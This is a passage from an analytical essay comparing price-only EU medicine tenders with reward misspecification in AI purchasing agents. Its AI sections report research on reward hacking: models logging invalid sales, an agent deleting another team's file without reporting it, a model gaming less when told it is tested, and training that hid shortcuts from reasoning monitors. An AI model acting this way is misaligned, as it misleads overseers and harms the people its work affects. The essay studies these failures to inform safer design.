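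The Act counts stock requirements in public tenders as national stock requirements. A hospital buyer that requires a reserve to meet its resilience duty may therefore have to show that the reserve won't harm patients abroad. Few hospitals could do that without help. The European Medicines Agency is to run a platform listing the stocks each country's laws require, which would at least show where the requirements overlap.

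Joint purchases are meant to help small markets that attract one bidder or none. When at least five countries ask the Commission to buy for them, they must commit to minimum quantities, which European buyers rarely do. Sokol expects this to strengthen the bargaining position of countries like Croatia. A bad choice of supplier could also do more harm, because a joint tender with a single winner would make every participating country depend on the same company. The Act requires resilience rules similar to those for national tenders, so the Commission would also have to consider choosing several winners.

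### Who gains and who pays

Manufacturers' support for the Act was mixed after Parliament's health committee approved a draft in December 2025, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. Medicines for Europe got the compulsory security-of-supply criteria it had lobbied for, but in a weak form. The European preference divides manufacturers more sharply, because a company with its own European ingredient plant gains a protected share of the market, while one that buys its ingredient in India can lose access to half of a tender. According to the Act, many off-patent suppliers have moved production out of the EU or get their ingredients from abroad.

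Those who pay for medicines object mainly to the cost, and there seems to be no official estimate of how much the preference will add to their bills. For example, a hospital group that buys a million imported packs at €0.50 each would spend €500,000. If it reserved half of that volume for European packs at €0.60 each, it would spend €550,000, or 10% more. Competition would limit the price in the reserved lot only if at least two European makers could bid, and for many ingredients there may be only one.

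An extra €50,000 a year is worth paying if it lowers the yearly risk of a €3 million outage by at least 1.7 percentage points. In the earlier table, replacing one of two Asian plants with a European one lowers the risk by 1.9 points, so it is just worth the money. Replacing both with a single European plant would cost at least as much and make an outage more likely.

German insurers raised the same objection to Germany's law. The EU Act addresses it with the exception for disproportionate costs, which protects hospital budgets but gives European plants less assurance of the steady demand they would need.

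Hospital pharmacists would have to do much of the work. Dealing with several suppliers already takes extra effort, and the Act adds supply-chain evidence and written justifications. Patients have the most to lose if a medicine runs out, and a European-made product doesn't help them if it doesn't arrive. The Commission must consult patient organisations, health professionals, payers and manufacturers before it writes the guidelines. Those guidelines could still settle how much a second ingredient source counts relative to a European one. The Commission's first evaluation of the Act is due five years after the duties begin, which would be 2032 at the earliest if the list comes out in 2027.

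## Automated optimizers: what carries over from the tender and what does not

The EU won't evaluate its new purchasing rules before 2032, and even then it can't rerun the same market under the old rules. AI researchers can train an agent on one score, measure how well it serves the objective they care about, then change the score or the agent and repeat the experiment. Their results are directly relevant to purchasing because large companies have begun to let AI agents negotiate with suppliers.

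### Nine flawed scores

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early set of such experiments in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and doing more of whatever raised a numerical reward. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks, trained agents on them, and then measured the true reward the agents earned.

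They sorted the flaws into three kinds:

- Wrong weights: the proxy covers everything the designer wants, but in the wrong proportions.
- Wrong concept: the proxy measures something else that is supposed to express the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- Wrong scope: the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push its traffic jams onto local streets.

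To see what happens as agents become more capable, Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand:

| Kind of flaw | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the agent controls some of them. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. Small networks learn to merge while slowing the other traffic only slightly. Above a certain size, the networks instead stop their cars on the ramp, which someone extrapolating from the small networks would not have predicted. Average speed rises because the many cars on the highway no longer have to brake, but the average commute gets much longer because the people on the ramp are stuck.

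Better information could also make outcomes worse. When the pandemic agent got more infection tests, its proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

In most of the simulations, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, but some agents still did harm. A buyer therefore can't defend a price-only rule by showing that cheap suppliers are usually good, because the contract goes to the cheapest supplier, which may be an exception.

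The researchers chose the flaws in the nine proxies, so the five harmful ones can't be used to estimate how often flawed scores do harm. Three of the four harmless proxies had the wrong weights, but the agents still did well, at least as the networks grew. One of these three, in Riverraid, did lower the true reward when agents trained for longer.

### Which kind of error a price-only tender makes

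A price-only tender has all three flaws. Its weights are wrong because it gives reliability no weight. Its concept is wrong because it uses the price of a pack as a proxy for the cost of supplying patients, which in Norway includes emergency purchases at 10 to 30 times the tender price. Its scope is wrong because it covers one buyer and one contract period, while the damage may come after the losing manufacturers have left the market, or in another country.

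If a price-only tender must be given a single label, "wrong concept" fits best. Pan and colleagues used that label for a pandemic score that left out political cost, much as a price-only tender leaves out reliability.

A buyer can correct one flaw in a tender and leave others in place. Giving reliability more points changes the weights, but bidders can earn some of those points with paperwork. Adding the expected cost of emergency purchases to each bid improves the concept, but the effects of a losing maker closing its plant are still left out of a two-year contract. The EU's preference for European production gives security of supply some weight, but the measure used is a plant's location, which is another error of concept.

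### Reward hacking in 2026

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when an AI system scores well through behaviour its designers didn't intend. The agents in Pan and colleagues' experiments were tiny by current standards, and each learned a single task. Today's language models can exploit the scoring of tasks they weren't trained on, including office work.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight test settings. In one, a model recording sales on the last day of the quarter can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague or has too large a discount. In another, a customer service model must send every customer a link for rating its work, but can raise its average rating by leaving the link out for angry customers. Every leading model they tested gamed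 the score at least sometimes in most of the settings.

They also compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed scores more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks, perhaps because so much of the training involved code.

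Developers can apparently prevent much of this. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published tests with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The task measured free space and did nothing to protect the other team's file, much as a price-only tender does nothing to protect a manufacturer's reserve stock.

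However, low rates in tests may not carry over to real work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a short and openly tentative study, tested Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

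### Selection and prompts

An optimizer can exploit a score without training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to optimize a score: training a model, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its instructions. Selection is most like a tender, because a price-only award picks the best-scoring bid from however many are submitted.

One of Wahi's numerical examples has five possible outputs. The most common is worthless, a less common one is the best, and the two rarest are poor but get the highest scores because the scorer overrates them. These are the average results of drawing several outputs at random and keeping the one with the highest score:

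| Outputs to choose from | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Choosing among eight outputs more than doubles the true value. Choosing among 100 gives a worse result than taking one at random, although the score keeps rising.

In a tender, the first few extra bidders probably bring in efficient manufacturers. With many bidders, the winner is more likely to be a rare firm whose price is low for a reason the buyer would reject, as with some of the Chinese winners that stopped delivering. Wahi's example uses invented numbers, though, and leaves out the benefit of having other bidders who can step in when the winner fails.

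Rewriting an AI system's instructions can go wrong in a similar way. Wahi describes a working system whose explanations were judged by a second AI model. An edit to the prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by getting the system to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. People can at least read a prompt and undo an edit, which is much harder with a change inside a trained network.

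### A penalty on what the monitor can see

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally penalized a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

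If the 26% applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. This was a small run and not part of any production model, but Google also had a comparable run without the penalty. Mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions.

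Monitors rely heavily on the reasoning that such a penalty distorts. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites results for AI judges that looked for hacks in records of agents' work. At a 5% false alarm rate, the judges caught 62% of hacks when they could read the agents' reasoning and 44% when they saw only the actions and their results.

The equivalent mistake in drug purchasing would be to fine manufacturers for announcing a shortage rather than for failing to deliver. Manufacturers would then announce fewer shortages, and pharmacies would get less warning.

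### Agents that choose suppliers

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses AI agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing, BP and other large buyers use similar services. In the same study, language models bargained with each other over a supply contract. They reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. The study deliberately left out the approval rules and human sign-off that companies add in practice. Its scores measure only the negotiation, so they would be the same if the supplier later failed.

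Other tests measure what a purchasing department would find easiest to count. In the procurement task of *EconEvals* (2025), a model has to get the most out of a fixed budget, and four reasoning models scored higher than four models without reasoning training. The best plan always uses at least 95% of the budget, so a model that kept 10% back for emergencies could not get full marks. *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (2025) cites a planning agent that a retailer tested in its live operations. Weekly data processing took about 40% less time and plans became 22% more accurate, but neither number measures how the plans hold up when a supplier fails.

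*Business Arena* (2026) makes reliability part of the task. Agents choose among 965 offers from 831 suppliers, some of which don't perform as advertised. To do well, an agent has to track what each supplier delivered and replace the bad ones instead of repeatedly taking the cheapest offer.

*MANGO Arena* (2026) tested a disruption in a simulated supply chain of four companies, which agents ran for twelve periods. In the fifth period, a fire destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production until the end of the seventh. The researchers tested three language models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna) alongside simple ordering rules. The chain filled 100% of demand with every model and rule, but the variance of the supplier's orders ranged from 6.6 to 179 times that of customer demand.

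All the agents scored 100%, which may mean that they were resilient or that three periods without production was too mild a test to tell them apart. Such swings are also costly in a real market, where a manufacturer has to hire, idle and rehire workers to follow them.

Even a resilience score can have the wrong weights. The benchmark in *From Topology to Trajectory* (2026) calculates its score by multiplying a supply chain's profit, relative to a baseline, by 100 minus its average risk. A chain with baseline profit and a risk of 20 scores 80. If it makes 20% more profit by letting the risk rise to 30, it scores 84. An agent trained on this score would accept a more fragile supply chain whenever the extra profit was large enough, and the higher score would count as greater resilience.

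### Where the comparison holds

Tenders and trained agents both optimize a number that is easy to obtain but leaves out something that takes resources to provide. Training also discards behaviour that earns less reward, much as a tender rejects higher bids, and under Theorem 1 this steady pressure drives an omitted quality to its minimum.

The harm is also rare and slow to appear, so the people in charge of a tender or an agent see a run of good scores. Most drug contracts end without a serious outage even if the winning supplier is fragile, and an agent can delete shared files for months before it deletes one that somebody needs.

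The drug cases only partly fit this pattern. German medicine stocks grew once the law required them, while ingredient production stayed where it was. But American shortages were also affected by a payment cut that left buyers' criteria unchanged.

### Buyers who may have got what they wanted

Payers may have known that cheap supply would be fragile and preferred it anyway. If so, the price-only award gave them what they wanted, and the objective was not misspecified. Dutch insurers can point to savings of up to €1 billion, and shortages cost an American hospital only about $60,000 a year.

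In one of Pan and colleagues' simulations, whether the agent failed depends on whose objective is used to judge it. The agent, which gave a patient insulin, learned to minimize the patient's health risk, and larger networks did this better by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the true objective as low expected cost, for a patient with little money. A patient who could easily afford the insulin would consider the same behaviour a success.

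The objection is probably right about many individual hospitals. A hospital that bears little of the harm from a shortage has chosen well for itself, and a better scoring formula wouldn't change its goals. The remedy in that case is a payment or a law that makes the hospital bear more of the harm.

But buyers can't knowingly accept a risk they don't know about, and American buyers often don't know which plant made a drug. They do react when a fault in a named product becomes public. Ishitani found that purchases fell by 60% after recalls. Governments in Germany and the EU have also rewritten their rules, which suggests that they didn't want the earlier results, though they may have changed their minds rather than discovered a mistake.

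A company that deploys a purchasing agent should ask the same question. If the agent saves the company money and its customers bear the shortages, the agent may be doing what the company wants.

### Suppliers with aims of their own

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish measures that fail without anyone's ill will from an adversarial case, in which someone with different aims knows the measure and exploits it. Tenders are adversarial because drug makers work for their owners and study the award rule before they set their prices. Training an AI agent usually isn't adversarial in this sense, because the designer builds the agent and it has no business of its own to protect.

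Theorem 1 doesn't depend on this difference. It assumes only that something keeps raising the score, and the networks that stopped cars on the ramp were trained only to increase their reward.

An agent's designer has remedies that a drug buyer lacks. The designer can change the agent's training, read its instructions and go back to an earlier version, while the buyer can't retrain a manufacturer and has to rely on contracts, inspections and penalties. This advantage shrinks if agents behave differently when they recognize a test, as Fable 5.2 seemed to, because the designer then faces some of the same difficulties as an inspector who announces the visit.

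The adversarial case also arises in automated purchasing, because suppliers, perhaps using agents of their own, can learn what the buyer's agent selects for. If it favours short delivery times, many suppliers will promise short delivery times whether or not they can keep the promise.

Some features of each case don't carry over to the other. A manufacturer that loses a tender can close its plant, which can't be restored from a backup the way an AI model can. Bad habits may also spread further in an AI model than in a company. Running down its stock doesn't normally lead a manufacturer to fake its test results, but InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

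### Slow correction

Courts, newspapers, patients and parliaments scrutinize drug tenders and can force changes to them. China has repeatedly rewritten its bidding formula since 2018, and Belgium gave up tendering after two attempts. An AI agent working inside a company does not get this public scrutiny.

This is a real difference, but public correction is slow. Germany widened its insurers' power to sign rebate contracts in 2007 and passed its law against shortages in 2023. The Dutch policy began in 2008, and the government commissioned its first evaluation of costs and benefits only after parliament asked for one in 2025. Public correction also depends on people seeing the harm, as they can with a shortage of fever syrup.

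A company can withdraw a bad agent in an afternoon once it knows the agent is bad. Until then, the agent makes many more decisions than a buyer using tenders. An agent that reorders every week chooses a supplier 520 times in ten years, compared with five times for a buyer with two-year contracts. Frequent choices aren't necessarily harmful, since Denmark chooses about 260 times in ten years and a manufacturer that loses there can soon win again. Harm is more likely if the agent picks the same supplier every time and the others sell nothing.

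Another risk is that if many hospitals used the same model with the same instructions, they might all choose the same supplier even without a national tender, as nearly all Dutch insurers once did for allopurinol.

### Shortages with other causes

Contaminated ingredients, infection waves and forecasting errors have caused shortages that no award rule would have prevented. The number of new shortages in the Netherlands halved between 2023 and 2025 even though more insurers had adopted the preference policy. If tenders explain only a small part of shortages, they are a poor example of a misspecified objective.

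The usual reply is that a price-only award can do harm without starting a shortage, because it can remove the stocks and spare plants that would have absorbed one. Gupta Strategists concluded this about allopurinol, and the jump in shortages in competitive German markets at the start of the pandemic is consistent with it. Neither the allopurinol case nor the German jump shows how many shortages a different award rule would have avoided.

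So the drug cases can't serve as evidence about AI. Pan and colleagues could change only the size of the network and attribute the fall in true reward to that change. Nobody has been able to do this with a national drug market. But the drug cases do offer AI designers a detailed account of how such a failure might develop where contracts, competitors and regulators all play a part.

### Putting a price on rare failures

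The designer of an automated purchasing system could start by adding the expected cost of an outage to each bid, as in the earlier example with suppliers A and B. The arithmetic is easy, but the chance of an outage is hard to estimate.

Suppose one supplier has a 2% chance of a serious outage in any year and another has a 10% chance. The chance of going ten years without one is 82% for the first supplier and 35% for the second. Ruling out a 10% annual risk at the usual 95% confidence level would take 29 years without an outage. An agent that learns from past deliveries, as in *Business Arena*, can identify suppliers that are often late, but it can't identify in time which of them relies on a plant that fails once a decade.

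For that, the agent needs facts about the supply chain, such as which plants make the ingredient, how much stock there is and who else depends on the same source. Somebody also has to check those facts. When TK's staff visited warehouses, they found only about 80% of the required stock. An agent reading the suppliers' own forms might have recorded 100%.

### Testing with outages

Before an agent places real orders, its designer can simulate supplier outages and measure how much demand goes unmet. The outages have to be long enough that some agents run out of stock. Suppose one agent keeps three weeks' stock and another keeps eight, and neither has a second supplier. In a three-week outage, both fill all orders. In a ten-week outage, the first fills 30% and the second 80%.

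The designer should also vary the failures, because an agent tuned on plant fires may do badly when a port closes or two suppliers turn out to share an ingredient plant. Wahi recommends withholding some test cases and some evidence of quality from whatever process proposes changes to the system. Given peralice's result, the simulated orders should also look as much like ordinary ones as possible.

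### Floors outside the agent's control

Some requirements shouldn't be traded against price. A designer might require two approved ingredient plants for every critical medicine, or let no plant supply more than half of the volume. Writing these rules into the agent's instructions may not be enough. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to exploit a particular feature of a task, the models exploited it much less often but did not stop completely. It is safer to have ordinary software check each order and refuse any that breaks the rules, because the software works the same way whatever the agent has learned.

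The same researchers found that models gamed their scores less when they could give up on a task. A purchasing agent should likewise be free to report that no bid is acceptable, and an honest report of this kind shouldn't lower its score.

Unlike a conventional tender, a central system can combine data on all its purchases and detect when two winners, or two different medicines, depend on the same plant. But suppliers will tend to offer exactly the required minimum, so the designer has to set each minimum high enough to be adequate.

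### Revising the score in time

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a small or medium-sized agent that people had found acceptable. The detectors worked on some tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one, where guessing would score 50%. A purchasing department could make the same comparison and look into large differences, but finding none wouldn't prove that nothing is wrong.

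It also needs evidence that does not affect the agent's score. Emergency purchases, stock levels and the number of suppliers still able to bid would all be useful, as long as the agent is not rewarded for improving only the reported figures.

Gupta Strategists proposed suspending the Dutch preference policy for some medicines and comparing them with a control group. An automated buyer could run such comparisons routinely by randomly assigning products to the old scoring rule or the new one. Shortages would be too rare to show quickly which rule works better, but stocks and supplier numbers change sooner, so the buyer could correct the scoring rule while the losing suppliers were still in business.
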